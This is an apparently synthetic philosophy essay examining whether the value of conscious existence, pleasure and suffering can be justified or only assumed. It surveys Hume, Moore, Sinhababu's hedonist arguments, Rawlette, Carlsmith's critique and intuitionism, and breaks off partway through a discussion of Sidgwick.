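# Can the value of conscious existence be justified, or only assumed?

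## What the question asks and what would count as a justification

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies which things are good or bad and what makes them so. Most people believe that pleasure is good, that suffering is bad, and that a conscious life can be worth having. Much of medicine and of the law on cruelty to animals depends on these beliefs. Philosophers disagree about the basis for them. Some think we can know through experience or reason that they are true, and others try to derive them from facts about living things. Some think they can only be assumed, and others trace them to what people happen to care about.

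### The regress of justification

The difficulty appears when someone keeps asking why. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a man who is asked why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, Hume thought, he can give no further reason. He could instead say that he needs health to work, work to earn money, and money to get pleasure, but then he could give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that such a chain cannot go on forever and that "something must be desirable on its own account".

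Hume's questioner asks about the man's motives. Suppose the questioner asks instead why pain is bad. The man may reply that pain keeps people from working or sleeping, but a pain that interrupted nothing would still seem bad. If he says that pain is bad because it hurts, the questioner can ask what is bad about hurting.

Philosophers call this a regress of justification. A belief needs a reason, the reason is usually another belief, and that belief needs a reason too. The chain can stop at an unsupported belief, form a circle, or continue without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a sceptic who holds that endless chains and circles justify nothing and that any stopping point is arbitrary.

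Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, they hold that no reason may repeat the belief it supports, and that no reason has enough support without a further reason for it. An analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* shows what seems wrong with this. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on for ever. Each borrower can say where the sugar came from, but nobody in the series had sugar of their own to lend. Sparks (2018), in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, knew of no philosopher who defends an endless chain for moral beliefs in particular.

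Circular justification has more defenders. Coherentists claim that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, as the entries in a crossword do, though they don't claim that a belief can prove itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* reports the sceptics' reply that many incompatible sets of beliefs are coherent, and that a set's coherence is no evidence of a connection with anything outside it. For example, the beliefs of someone who consistently admired suffering would also pass the test of coherence.

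The remaining option is to stop, which foundationalists defend by saying that something other than further beliefs justifies some beliefs. According to Sparks, the traditional candidates are an experience ("I can just see it") and the content of the belief, which a person need only understand in order to accept. The sceptic's best reply appeals to disagreement. If Thelma and Louise hold opposite views about eating meat, and each knows what the other thinks, it is hard to believe that both can be justified without offering any reason. This reply has more force against the claim that life is worth having, which thoughtful people have long disputed, than against the claim that pain is bad, which few people dispute.

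### Intrinsic value, consciousness and valence

A thing has instrumental value when it is good for what it leads to, as money is. It has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, and intrinsic disvalue when it is bad for its own sake. A thing can have both kinds of value, and it can be good in one way but bad in the other. A dog bite is bad in itself because it hurts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that the pain may also be useful, since a person who has been bitten is more careful afterwards.

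If we keep asking "what is good about that?", the answers end at something with intrinsic value. Moen (2012) explains in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* why this makes intrinsic value hard to justify. A person can justify prosperity by pointing to the food and medicine it buys. Nobody can justify an ultimate value this way, because a value that needed something further to make it good would not be ultimate.

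Something may still be said for an ultimate value, because the chain of good things, each owing its goodness to the next, is different from the chain of beliefs, each owing its justification to the next. The badness of pain may not depend on any further evil, but a person may still need evidence to believe this, just as a physicist needs evidence to say that a particle has no parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), most philosophers think that even intrinsic value depends on descriptive features of the thing that has it. "Because it hurts" can therefore correctly explain why pain is bad without helping someone who doubts that hurting is bad.

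The same entry distinguishes what is good for someone from what is good without qualification. A villain's good health is good for the villain, but it may not make the world better. An argument that settles whether something is good in one sense may not settle whether it is good in the other.

A creature has phenomenal consciousness when there is something it is like to be that creature. This includes seeing red and tasting soup as well as feeling pain, and it does not require intelligence or self-awareness. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. Calling an experience unpleasant in this sense describes how it feels and leaves open whether it is bad. In *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, Lee (2018) distinguishes consciousness from valence, but assumes that positive valence is good and negative valence bad. Lee does this for ease of discussion, and the argument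 does not depend on it. Writers on value often make the same assumption, which is the one a persistent questioner wants defended.

### Three claims that people run together

"Conscious existence is valuable" can mean at least three things.

The most modest claim is that some experiences are good or bad in themselves, such as the pleasure of a warm bath or the pain of a kidney stone. A bolder claim is that consciousness itself is good, so any experience has some value, however dull or unpleasant. A third claim is that conscious existence as a whole, meaning the entire life of a being that has experiences, can be worth having.

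None of these implies the next. Lee observes that if good experiences were enough to make consciousness itself good, terrible experiences would by the same reasoning make it bad. Someone can also accept that there are good and bad experiences but think that the bad outweigh the good in every life, so that no life is worth having. And consciousness might have some value of its own that the suffering in a particular life outweighs. Judging a whole life requires a way to add up or compare what it contains, and something to compare the life with.

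The claims nevertheless appear together, sometimes in a single paragraph. In a passage from *Mortal Questions* (1979) that Lee quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel says that some elements of experience make life better and others make it worse, and that what remains without them is "emphatically positive". He concludes that life is worth living even when the bad elements are plentiful. A reader may accept the first claim and reject the other two.

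### What "only by assumption" can mean

The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that any stopping point is arbitrary. This premise sounds plausible partly because "assumption" can mean several things.

Some assumptions are arbitrary choices, like calling heads before a coin toss, where nothing favours the choice over its opposite. If "suffering is bad" were an assumption of this kind, someone who started from "suffering is good" would be making no mistake.

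An assumption can also be self-evident, meaning that understanding it properly is enough to justify believing it. "Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other" is a familiar candidate. People do not derive it from anything more obvious, but they do not pick it at random either. Intuitionists believe that some claims about good and bad are also self-evident, and that people can know them without inferring them from other claims.

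Presuppositions are claims that people have to take for granted to pursue an inquiry at all. A doctor who runs a trial to find the better of two painkillers presupposes that relief from pain is worth having, and no result of the trial could confirm that. Philosophers called contextualists hold that a moral belief needs no argument where the context does not call for one. The sceptical reply in *Moral Skepticism* is that social contexts are often corrupt and that no context is enough by itself to show that a belief is true. Slave traders also had inquiries with presuppositions, so at most, a presupposition has to be accepted by those who have good reason to carry on with the inquiry.

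Finally, an assumption may be a hypothesis that gains support from its consequences. A physicist can adopt a postulate without claiming that it is self-evident, and keep it because its consequences agree with observation. Bertrand Russell, in a remark that Sparks uses as an epigraph, distinguished the question of why we should believe a set of propositions from the question of which smallest and simplest group of propositions the set can be deduced from. A claim can therefore come first in a deduction without being the one people are most sure of. Applied to value, this method would support "suffering is bad" on the grounds that it explains why torture is wrong and why anaesthetics were an improvement. But these results are also value judgements, so anyone who doubts the postulate is likely to doubt them too.

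Only an assumption made as if by coin toss is plainly arbitrary. Even if nobody can derive the value of conscious existence from anything more basic, it doesn't follow that people merely choose to believe in it. To show that, a sceptic must also argue that the belief is not self-evident, that no inquiry worth pursuing requires it, and that its consequences give it no support.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

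Could a philosopher avoid assumptions about value altogether by starting from plain facts? Two classic arguments stand in the way.

The older one comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III, Part I. Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every angle and look for the fact they call vice. He said they would find motives, passions, thoughts and actions, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object". He located the vice in the observer's feeling of disapproval. He then complained that writers on morality move suddenly from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step.

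The same gap exists for pain. "This migraine is intensely unpleasant" does not logically entail that the migraine is bad. The inference becomes valid if we add the premise that whatever is intensely unpleasant is bad, but that premise is the belief that needs support. More facts about nerves, behaviour or evolution do not close the gap.

The gap rules out deducing a conclusion about value from purely descriptive premises. It is compatible with the view that a premise about value is self-evident. It may also allow facts to justify beliefs about value, because one belief can justify another without entailing it. Dark clouds, for example, justify expecting rain without guaranteeing it. In Sparks's ethical example, the thought that an old man has collapsed and is in pain seems enough, with no further premise, to justify the thought that something bad has happened.

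The usual objection is that such an inference relies on a hidden principle. The philosopher William Frankena, for example, held that a person who condemns an act because it injures someone tacitly assumes that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks replies that this principle is false as it stands, since some injurious acts are permissible, so it is odd to attribute it to every careful reasoner. Sparks also argues that requiring a stated principle for every inference leads to a regress of its own. Lewis Carroll showed this in a dialogue where a tortoise accepts every premise of a proof, and every added principle that links the premises to the conclusion, but still declines to draw the conclusion.

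The reply about false principles is weaker for pain than for injury. "Intense pain is bad in itself" has far fewer apparent exceptions than "injurious acts are wrong", so people quite plausibly do rely on it. The reply from Carroll is stronger, but it helps mainly those who already find the inference reasonable. Someone who doubts that pain is bad will doubt the step from "he is in pain" to "something bad has happened" for the same reason.

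### Moore's open question

If "good" simply meant "pleasant", "this is good" would follow from "this is pleasant" just as "he is unmarried" follows from "he is a bachelor". The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against this definition in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903).

Moore tested any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether the thing it describes is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", the question "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be the same as "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Moore thought anyone who considers the two questions can tell that they differ. The first is open, meaning that a person can understand it perfectly and still wonder about the answer. He got the same result with a subtler definition, on which the good is what people desire to desire. He concluded that "good" stands for something simple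 that no definition can capture.

If the test works, it shows that the thought that something is good differs from the thought that it is pleasant, but it leaves open whether pleasure is good. Moore allowed that what people desire to desire might always be good, and his reasoning also leaves room for a universal link between pleasure and goodness. Such a link would be a substantive truth that could not be established by definition.

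Naturalists about value, who hold that goodness is identical with some descriptive feature of the world, have a more ambitious reply. They argue that two concepts can pick out one thing, and that it can take an investigation to discover this. For someone who has never studied chemistry, whether water is H2O is an open question, even though water is H2O. Goodness and pleasantness might likewise be one property with two names. PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy* notes that Moore did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties, and the naturalists' reply depends on that distinction.

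The reply shows that the identity could be true without being obvious, but it gives no reason to believe it. Chemists had a reason in the case of water, because its composition explained how it boils, freezes and dissolves salt. It is much less clear what pleasantness would have to explain to count as goodness. The words "water" and "good" also seem to behave differently. If lakes and rivers had turned out to contain another compound, that compound would have been water, but no discovery about what people have been calling "good" seems able to make agony good. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that Moore's argument has met many objections over the past century, and that its most influential defenders now base it on the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Judging that something is good already involves taking a view that bears on what to do, and it is hard to see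 how a purely descriptive judgement could have that role.

### Five positions

Philosophers who try to answer the persistent questioner fall into five broad camps. The first holds that people discover that pleasure is good and pain is bad by attending to the experiences themselves. Some defenders of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only displeasure is intrinsically bad, argue for it this way. The second camp holds that certain claims about value are self-evident to reason, much like the axioms of arithmetic. The third appeals to what living things desire or strive for, as John Stuart Mill did in his proof that happiness is desirable. The fourth treats the value of experience as a postulate, to be judged by the system of beliefs it makes possible. The fifth follows Hume's appeal to sentiment and holds that things have value only because someone values them.

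## The view that experience itself shows its value

The first camp holds that the experience of pain can end the regress of reasons. When the man in Hume's example can give no further reason for hating pain, its members would tell him to attend to the pain instead. This method is phenomenal introspection, in which a person forms beliefs about an experience by attending to what it is like. People clearly learn this way that a headache throbs, but it is disputed whether they also learn that it is bad.

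### What people notice when they attend to pain

A cook who touches a hot pan could be wrong about the pan, since she might be dreaming, and about whether she has damaged her hand. It is much harder to see how she could be wrong that it hurts. The essay *On the Intrinsic Badness of Suffering* makes this point with Descartes's evil demon, an imaginary being that can deceive a person about almost everything. The demon could make the cook falsely believe that she had burned her hand, but she would still be right that she felt as if she had.

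Defenders think the badness is part of what the cook notices. She does not seem to detect a neutral sensation first and then decide that it is bad. Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reports that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something tasty, considers the experience, and becomes convinced again.

*On the Intrinsic Badness of Suffering* turns this impression into an argument. To some people, badness seems essential to suffering. How things seem is evidence of how they are, unless there is reason for doubt. Considered judgements about the nature of our own experiences are also among our best-justified beliefs. So these people should believe that suffering is bad, and that belief is among their best justified.

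The essay concedes that its first premise is its weakest, because it will not persuade anyone who experiences suffering as neutral. The last premise is at least as doubtful. It applies to the belief that a burn throbs, but it applies to the belief that a burn is bad only if badness is a feature of the experience in the way that throbbing is. Without that premise, the claim that suffering is bad has only the modest support that any claim gets from seeming true, and many moral beliefs unrelated to pleasure or pain have that support too.

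Some defenders therefore appeal to direct acquaintance, people's supposed unmediated awareness of the qualities of their own experience. A person may infer a fire next door from smoke, but they don't need such evidence to know that they are in pain. Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends the idea that in some introspective judgements the experience and the person's grasp of it overlap. That would leave little room for error about how an experience feels, but it doesn't settle whether people can also grasp value this way.

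The view also works best if pleasure is a feeling. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks it is an attitude, and that different pleasures feel almost nothing alike. Sinhababu replies that all pleasures feel good despite their differences, just as a lemon and a sunny sky look very different but both look bright. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (2025) raises another problem for attitude theories. An attitude has to be about something, but some pleasant states, such as bliss in meditation, do not seem to be.

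### Sinhababu's Reliability Argument

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), Sinhababu defends introspection by comparing it with other ways of forming moral beliefs. His Reliability Argument has three premises.

The first premise (R1) defines the reliability of a process as the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, it is 95.4% reliable. Someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a 95.4% chance of being true.

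The second premise (R2) is that phenomenal introspection is reliable when it leads people to believe that pleasure is good. Sinhababu looks at introspection's record on non-moral beliefs, because checking its record on moral beliefs would require already knowing which of them are true. People learn by introspection that their experiences of sound have volume, and that their experience of a lemon's yellow is bright. Doubting such beliefs in general would be a bizarre scepticism about one's own mind. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent critic of introspection, allows that people can tell whether they are in serious pain.

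Sinhababu compares the next step to Galileo's turning his telescope to the sky. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on Earth, so Galileo had reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Introspection is accurate about volume and brightness, which should likewise give us reason to trust it about goodness.

A person can introspect only their own pleasure, but Sinhababu thinks the goodness they find in it is present in everyone's. If two people have exactly the same experience, it has the same intrinsic features in both. Someone who finds volume in their own experiences of sound expects other people's to have volume too. In the same way, someone who finds goodness in their own pleasure should expect it in other people's.

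The third premise (R3) is that no other process is independently reliable about morality. "Independently" means that the process can produce true moral beliefs without starting from any. Trusting a wise friend does not qualify, since it works only if the friend is already right. Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He then identifies goodness with pleasure on grounds of simplicity, as scientists identified water with H2O without testing all the water in the world.

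Someone who only wants to know whether pleasure is good could accept R2 and ignore R3. But Sinhababu's case for R3 is so broad that, if R2 failed, that case would also count against the belief that pleasure is good.

### The argument from moral disagreement

That case rests mainly on how much people disagree about morality. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu sets out a sceptical argument with four premises:

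1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. Moral disagreement is widespread.
3. Where there is widespread error about a topic, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
4. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

The first two premises imply that moral error is widespread. All four together imply that we should give up all our moral beliefs. Sinhababu accepts the first three but rejects the fourth because he thinks introspection is the one exception to it.

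His evidence of disagreement comes largely from history. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats the killings as a minor event in a happy ending. In the Book of Deuteronomy, God commands the Israelites to wipe out whole peoples. Societies have disagreed just as deeply about slavery and the treatment of animals.

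Perhaps these people shared our values and were wrong about the facts. Two doctors who agree that healing is right can disagree about whether a drug heals. Sinhababu answers that the moral belief often comes first. People who already think that men should have authority over women, for example, easily accept that women are less rational. Where all cultures agree, as they may about providing for elderly parents, the cause of their agreement may still be unreliable, since parents influence their children's moral education.

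If humans generally form moral beliefs badly, each of us has reason to suspect our own, even if we feel sure of them. We rely on the same kind of reason when we believe we have an appendix. Sinhababu points out that most people have no direct evidence of theirs, but believe they have one because investigators have found one in other people.

A process that produces most of our moral beliefs must also have produced much of the error in them. Sinhababu thinks this rules out ordinary moral intuition, whether it comes from reason or from emotion. It also undermines reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, because that method starts from the beliefs in doubt. Conceptual analysis is reliable, but it cannot establish that anything is good. Introspection produces only two moral beliefs, that pleasure is good and that displeasure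 is bad, so it could be reliable even if most moral beliefs are false.

Some other minor process could escape in the same way. *Is pleasure the only intrinsic good* (2009) proposes practical reason as one, and argues that it shows that truth is good in itself. Sinhababu would want evidence that such a process is reliable, perhaps from its record on non-moral questions.

Sinhababu admits that nobody can say precisely how much disagreement the argument needs. The argument also assumes that moral facts are objective. Someone who thinks value depends on attitudes can deny the first premise, and then has no sceptical problem for introspection to solve.

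People have disagreed about pleasure, too. A person who feels guilty about sex may think that sexual pleasure is bad. Sinhababu attributes this belief to the guilt and claims that introspection alone always leads people to judge pleasure good. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test, because if every judgement against pleasure is attributed to some other process, no amount of disagreement could count against introspection.

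### Whether reliability about volume extends to value

Galileo's inference was good because a telescope bends light from a ship and light from a moon in the same way. It is less clear that introspection works the same way on volume and on value. Volume and brightness are features of how an experience is. If badness is another such feature, introspection should be able to detect it. But if calling a pain bad means that there is reason to prevent it, introspection has no record of success with anything similar, because all its known successes are at describing experience.

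Sinhababu raises a version of this worry against rivals who defend moral intuition on the grounds that the same faculty is reliable in mathematics. He argues that a process can be reliable in general but unreliable on a particular topic. Testimony is usually trustworthy, for example, but a compulsive gambler's testimony about the next spin of the roulette wheel is not. Sinhababu can say that intuition has a bad record in ethics and that introspection does not. But the lack of a bad record is weaker evidence of reliability than a good record, and introspection has no independently checkable record on questions of value.

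The inference therefore needs a further reason to think that value is the same kind of property as volume and brightness. Sinhababu tries to give one with a theory of what moral value is.

### The Universality Argument

The theory appears in his second argument, which also has three premises. The first (U1) is that a thing is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers. A moral perceiver is any being, such as one of Tolkien's hobbits, that could have feelings like hope and horror and take them to represent the world. The premise is about what these beings should feel, because they may actually enjoy very different things.

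The second premise (U2) explains this "should" by stating that a thing should please someone if and only if it makes that person's pleasure accurate. Sinhababu thinks feelings represent the world much as perceptions do. A person who looks at a triangle should see a triangle, and in the same sense a person should feel hope or horror when the feeling matches its object. As evidence that feelings cause moral beliefs, he cites experiments in which a bad smell, or annoying typography on a questionnaire, led people to judge unsavoury acts more harshly.

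The third premise (U3) is that only pleasure makes pleasure accurate for all possible moral perceivers. Sinhababu argues that for many kinds of representation, being accurate means being the same as what is represented. An accurate quotation repeats the original words, and empathy is accurate when it matches what the other person feels. Hope is pleasant, so hoping that a friend will enjoy a holiday accurately represents the friend's pleasure. Delight at the outbreak of a war is usually inaccurate, because the war will cause suffering.

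The three premises together imply that a thing is good exactly when it is pleasure. If so, someone who detects pleasure by introspection has detected value, and the gap in the Reliability Argument closes.

U3 is the hardest premise to accept. Many representations are accurate without resembling what they represent. A thermometer's reading can correctly show that a room is hot without being hot itself, and a true belief about a triangle does not have three sides. Sinhababu chooses sameness largely because it gives all perceivers a single standard, whereas other theories of representation would let accuracy vary with a person's culture or with whatever causes their feelings. But this is a reason to choose sameness only for someone who already believes in a universal moral standard. A doubter could agree that hope resembles pleasure and still ask why anyone ought to hope for pleasure.

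Sinhababu expects some philosophers to object that "should" cannot be reduced to sameness. He compares them to alchemists who thought water was a basic element, and argues that reductions are justified by what they explain. His reduction would explain why everyone should feel horror at the suffering of animals in factory farms. But nobody can observe that everyone should feel horror the way chemists could observe how water behaves. Someone who doubts that suffering is bad will doubt that there is anything to explain.

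### Rawlette's account of the concept of goodness

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette instead holds that goodness is itself a feeling. She developed the view in her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, under the name Hewitt), and later in a book, *The Feeling of Value* (2016). In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, Sprigge (2000) had already sympathetically discussed a theory that identifies intrinsic value with the pleasurable quality of experiences.

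According to Rawlette, all positive experiences share a felt quality that can only be accurately described as "goodness". People get the concept of goodness from feeling this quality, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red. Negative experiences share a quality of badness. Rawlette thinks the feeling is itself the value, not a sign of some value that exists elsewhere. She also considers this value objective, in the sense that it does not depend on anyone's judgement. A person having an experience of red has it whatever they believe about it, and she thinks the same is true of an experience that feels bad.

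Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who rejects this sort of realism, thinks that the painfulness of pain lies in our inclination to fight it. She notes that pain is less horrible for someone who can relax. Medical evidence seems at first to support her, since patients who take morphine often report that they still have the pain but no longer care about it. The philosopher Richard Hall inferred that the negative reaction can disappear while the feeling stays the same, and that the feeling is therefore not intrinsically bad.

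Rawlette draws the opposite conclusion from the same cases. She separates the bodily sensations in pain, which have a location and may be sharp or dull, from the feeling of badness. On her reading, morphine removes the feeling of badness and leaves the sensations. The patients' reports fit both readings, because "I no longer care about it" could describe the loss of either a feeling or an attitude.

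If the concept of goodness comes from the way pleasure feels, pleasure is by definition good in at least one respect. Moore's question of whether pleasure is good would then be closed. Rawlette offers two reasons why it seems open. One is that people also use "good" to mean good all things considered, which depends on a thing's effects, and nobody can work those out from the concept alone. The other is that people easily mistake the good or bad things they associate with pleasure for part of its intrinsic value.

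This leads to a difficulty. Suppose a torturer enjoys his work, and an observer says there is nothing good about this pleasure. Some people would agree, while others would say the observer is wrong because the pleasure is at least good for the torturer. According to Rawlette, however, the observer is contradicting himself, as he would be if he called someone a married bachelor. Her first explanation does not help if he has already set aside the effects of the pleasure. Her second might, but it would mean that a sincere and careful speaker has failed to notice a contradiction in a very short sentence.

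Her view also implies that many ordinary beliefs are strange. People who think knowledge is good in itself would be attributing to it the special way that pleasure feels. They may be wrong about knowledge, but this does not seem to be their mistake.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Sinhababu and Rawlette believe that goodness is a natural property, while other defenders of introspection think it is a non-natural one. Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), argues that direct acquaintance cannot justify belief in the value of pleasure on either view. For the sake of argument, he grants that direct acquaintance exists and that pleasure is a distinctive feeling. He also agrees that our conviction that pleasure is good is unusually strong, but he disputes that it comes from a uniquely secure source.

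Carlsmith tests this with a story about Phoebe, a physicist who is close to a great discovery and has a loving family. Phoebe does not want to live in an experience machine, an imaginary device that would give her a more pleasant life with an unreal family and false theories of physics. She has hung a signed and witnessed refusal on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, convinced that only pleasure and pain matter, drugs her one night and puts her in one. He leaves an android in her place so that her family will not notice. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain.

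Wendell, a neighbor, sees Allan override Phoebe's refusal and thinks this is wrong, even if there is now more pleasure in the world. He also thinks the pleasure of his hot bath is good. To show that acquaintance supports hedonism, defenders of this argument have to explain why Wendell's belief about the bath is better justified than his belief that Allan did wrong.

#### If value is something beyond nature

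Suppose first that goodness is something beyond all descriptive facts, as non-naturalists claim. Carlsmith uses "natural" broadly, so that it covers feelings even if they are not physical, because they are part of what is the case rather than what ought to be. Non-naturalists usually accept that goodness itself has no effects. If so, we would have the same moral beliefs even if goodness belonged to eating bricks, or if nothing were good. Acquaintance with pleasure does not remove this problem, because a hot bath would feel exactly the same in a world where only eating bricks was good.

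Carlsmith imagines a hedonist trying to persuade a nihilist, someone who believes that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that she cannot be wrong about how it feels. The hedonist concludes that she cannot be wrong that pleasure is good. She replies that she never said it was good, and was only describing an experience when she said that it feels good. Calling pleasure good, in the sense that matters here, means that it should be promoted, or that people have reason to bring it about.

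The argument seemed to work because "good" appeared in both claims. If we replace the first "good" with "pleasant", the argument becomes "pleasure feels pleasant, so there is reason to promote it". A reader may still accept this, but it now looks like the same step from "is" to "ought" that needed support.

A defender could reply that anyone acquainted with pleasure is acquainted with all of its properties, including its goodness. Carlsmith sees no reason to believe this. Someone acquainted with the look of yellow can tell that it is bright because brightness is part of that look, but non-naturalists themselves deny that goodness is part of how pleasure feels. Experiences also have many properties that attention to them does not reveal, such as a headache being the third this month or the result of drinking too little water.

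Defenders could also add a separate faculty, such as rational intuition, that gives people knowledge of value. But Wendell could then use the same faculty to learn that Allan wronged Phoebe. Acquaintance would no longer explain how people know about value, and pleasure would lose its special status.

Bastian Stern's Oxford dissertation, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value* (2016), examines several ways of extending acquaintance to value. Stern argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good, and he asks whether this makes beliefs about the value of pleasure especially secure. One proposal borrows from naive realism, the view that a person who sees a tree is in direct contact with the tree itself, and holds that pleasure puts us in similar contact with value. Another starts from an account of how acquaintance justifies beliefs about what experiences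 are like, and extends it to beliefs about their value. Stern rejects both. After considering a range of accounts of introspective acquaintance, he argues that the one he finds most appealing should not be extended to value. He concludes that although we experience pleasure as good, acquaintance does not protect the belief that it is good from sceptical doubt.

#### If value is a natural property

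Now suppose goodness is a natural property. If it is pleasure, anyone acquainted with pleasure is acquainted with goodness. But someone still has to show that goodness is pleasure and not, say, the satisfaction of desires or respect for people's choices. Carlsmith thinks naturalists have to do this by explaining how the word "good" picks out one property among many. They might offer a definition, or say that "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. They could then investigate which things have that property. We can't learn which account of the word is correct by attending to a hot bath.

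Carlsmith finds two main claims in Rawlette's argument. The first is that pleasure has a special feel with which we are acquainted, and the second is that "goodness" means this feel. Wendell can easily accept the first. When he asks why he should accept the second, the hedonist has to give him an argument about concepts, and he cannot tell from his acquaintance with hot baths whether that argument is sound. If he accepts the second claim, then saying that he is acquainted with the goodness of his bath means only that he is acquainted with its pleasantness.

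Carlsmith also suspects that disputes between naturalists and nihilists are often about words. Both sides can agree on every fact about the world, including that pleasant experiences exist, and differ only over whether to call some of those facts "goodness".

### How defenders can reply

Rawlette had anticipated the charge that she confuses feeling good with being good. She says that she identifies the two deliberately, and that it is no accident that we use one word for both. This answers the charge of carelessness, but her argument again depends on her theory of where the concept of goodness comes from. That theory could be true, but Carlsmith argues that we would have to judge it as we judge other theories about concepts, so we could not be as certain of it as we are of our own pains.

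Sinhababu is less exposed to the second half of the dilemma, because he gives separate arguments that goodness is pleasure. But he admits that two things can be identical even if a person who detects one cannot tell that the other is present. On his naturalism, then, introspection could find goodness, but there is no guarantee that anyone will recognise it. He suggests that we introspect to find out whether we do. He cites the philosophers Robert Shaver and Shelly Kagan, who report that the value of pleasure is evident, or virtually self-evident, to anyone who experiences it. But a nihilist can have the same experience and describe it differently, and Sinhababu needs the Universality Argument to decide which description is correct.

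Another possible reply is that the nihilist in Carlsmith's dialogue is discussing suffering in the abstract, from a position of comfort, and might think differently while passing a kidney stone. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, follows Bertrand Russell in treating acquaintance as a kind of knowledge distinct from knowing that something is true. People who care too little about the suffering of others may lack this knowledge, and empathy brings them closer to it. If Atiq is right, a calm description of pain leaves out something important.

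The reply helps explain why arguments about suffering can seem empty to someone in agony. But a nihilist with a kidney stone would want the pain to stop, and we would also expect this if pain were bad only because people care about it. Her experience shows how strongly she objects to the pain, but not whether anyone would have a reason to stop it if nobody objected.

The bibliography *Introspective hedonism* lists several papers on the question published since Carlsmith's essay, including Martin Dimitrov's *Direct acquaintance with intrinsic value* (2024).

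### Carlsmith's mystery view

Carlsmith thinks one idea in the appeal to consciousness is worth keeping, namely that dualists about consciousness face a problem much like the one non-naturalists face about value. Dualists believe that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. But when a person says "I am conscious", physical causes move the person's mouth. If consciousness is not among those causes, it is hard to see how the words could be a reliable sign of it. Similarly, if goodness has no effects, it is hard to see how a person's saying "pleasure is good" could be a reliable sign that it is.

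One response is that consciousness and value are both part of the ordinary natural world, and Carlsmith thinks this is probably right. But many people find this hard to believe about consciousness. They are confident that they know they are conscious, even though they cannot explain how they could know it if consciousness is not physical. If there is an explanation that nobody has found yet, something similar might explain how people know about value. Carlsmith calls this the mystery view and treats it as his main alternative to a more reductive account.

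The view risks linking consciousness and value merely because both are mysterious. Carlsmith mentions attempts to explain consciousness by quantum mechanics as a warning. He thinks the comparison with value is better because, in both cases, people seem to know about something that lies outside the physical causes of their beliefs.

Even if the mystery view is correct, it gives little support to hedonism. Knowledge of mathematics raises a similar puzzle, and mathematics is not about feelings. Whatever lets people know about numbers and consciousness might also let them know that pleasure is good, but it might equally let Wendell know that Allan wronged Phoebe.

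## The view that reason grasps its value as self-evident

Intuitionists compare knowing that suffering is bad with knowing that nothing can be red and green all over at once. Nobody checks every red thing to find this out, or infers it from something more obvious. Many intuitionists would accept that Wendell can know Allan wronged Phoebe in the same way, since they never thought this kind of knowledge was limited to pleasure and pain.

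### Justification without proof

Robert Audi, a contemporary intuitionist, says that a self-evident claim need not be obvious. He agrees that adequately understanding such a claim is enough to justify believing it, but reaching that understanding can take time, and a person who has it may still not believe the claim. For example, if nobody had ever had a brother or sister, nobody would ever have had a first cousin. Many people have to think about what a cousin is before they see that this is true, but they don't need evidence about actual families. Audi also denies that self-evident claims have to be certain. Understanding a claim can justify believing it without removing all doubt, and people can be wrong about which claims are self-evident.

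Reasoning can still help someone see a self-evident truth. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), noticed that first principles are supposed to need no proof, yet people rarely accept them without some defence. He answered with Aristotle's distinction between what comes first in logic and what comes first in a particular person's mind. A teacher might draw a family tree to help a pupil see that the claim about cousins is true, although its truth does not depend on the drawing.

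### Sidgwick's four conditions

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) listed four conditions that an apparently self-evident claim must meet to be as certain as possible. He thought that a feeling of certainty was not enough, and that the premises of any trustworthy argument must at least come close to meeting these conditions.

The terms of the claim must be clear and precise, but "suffering is bad" is less precise than it looks. Hookom (2011), in *But What Kind of Badness*, points out that a foul smell is unpleasant without being painful, so we need to know whether it counts as suffering. "Bad" might mean bad for the sufferer or bad without qualification, and it might mean bad in one respect or bad all things considered. A more careful version would be that every unpleasant experience is bad in itself to some degree, because of how it feels.

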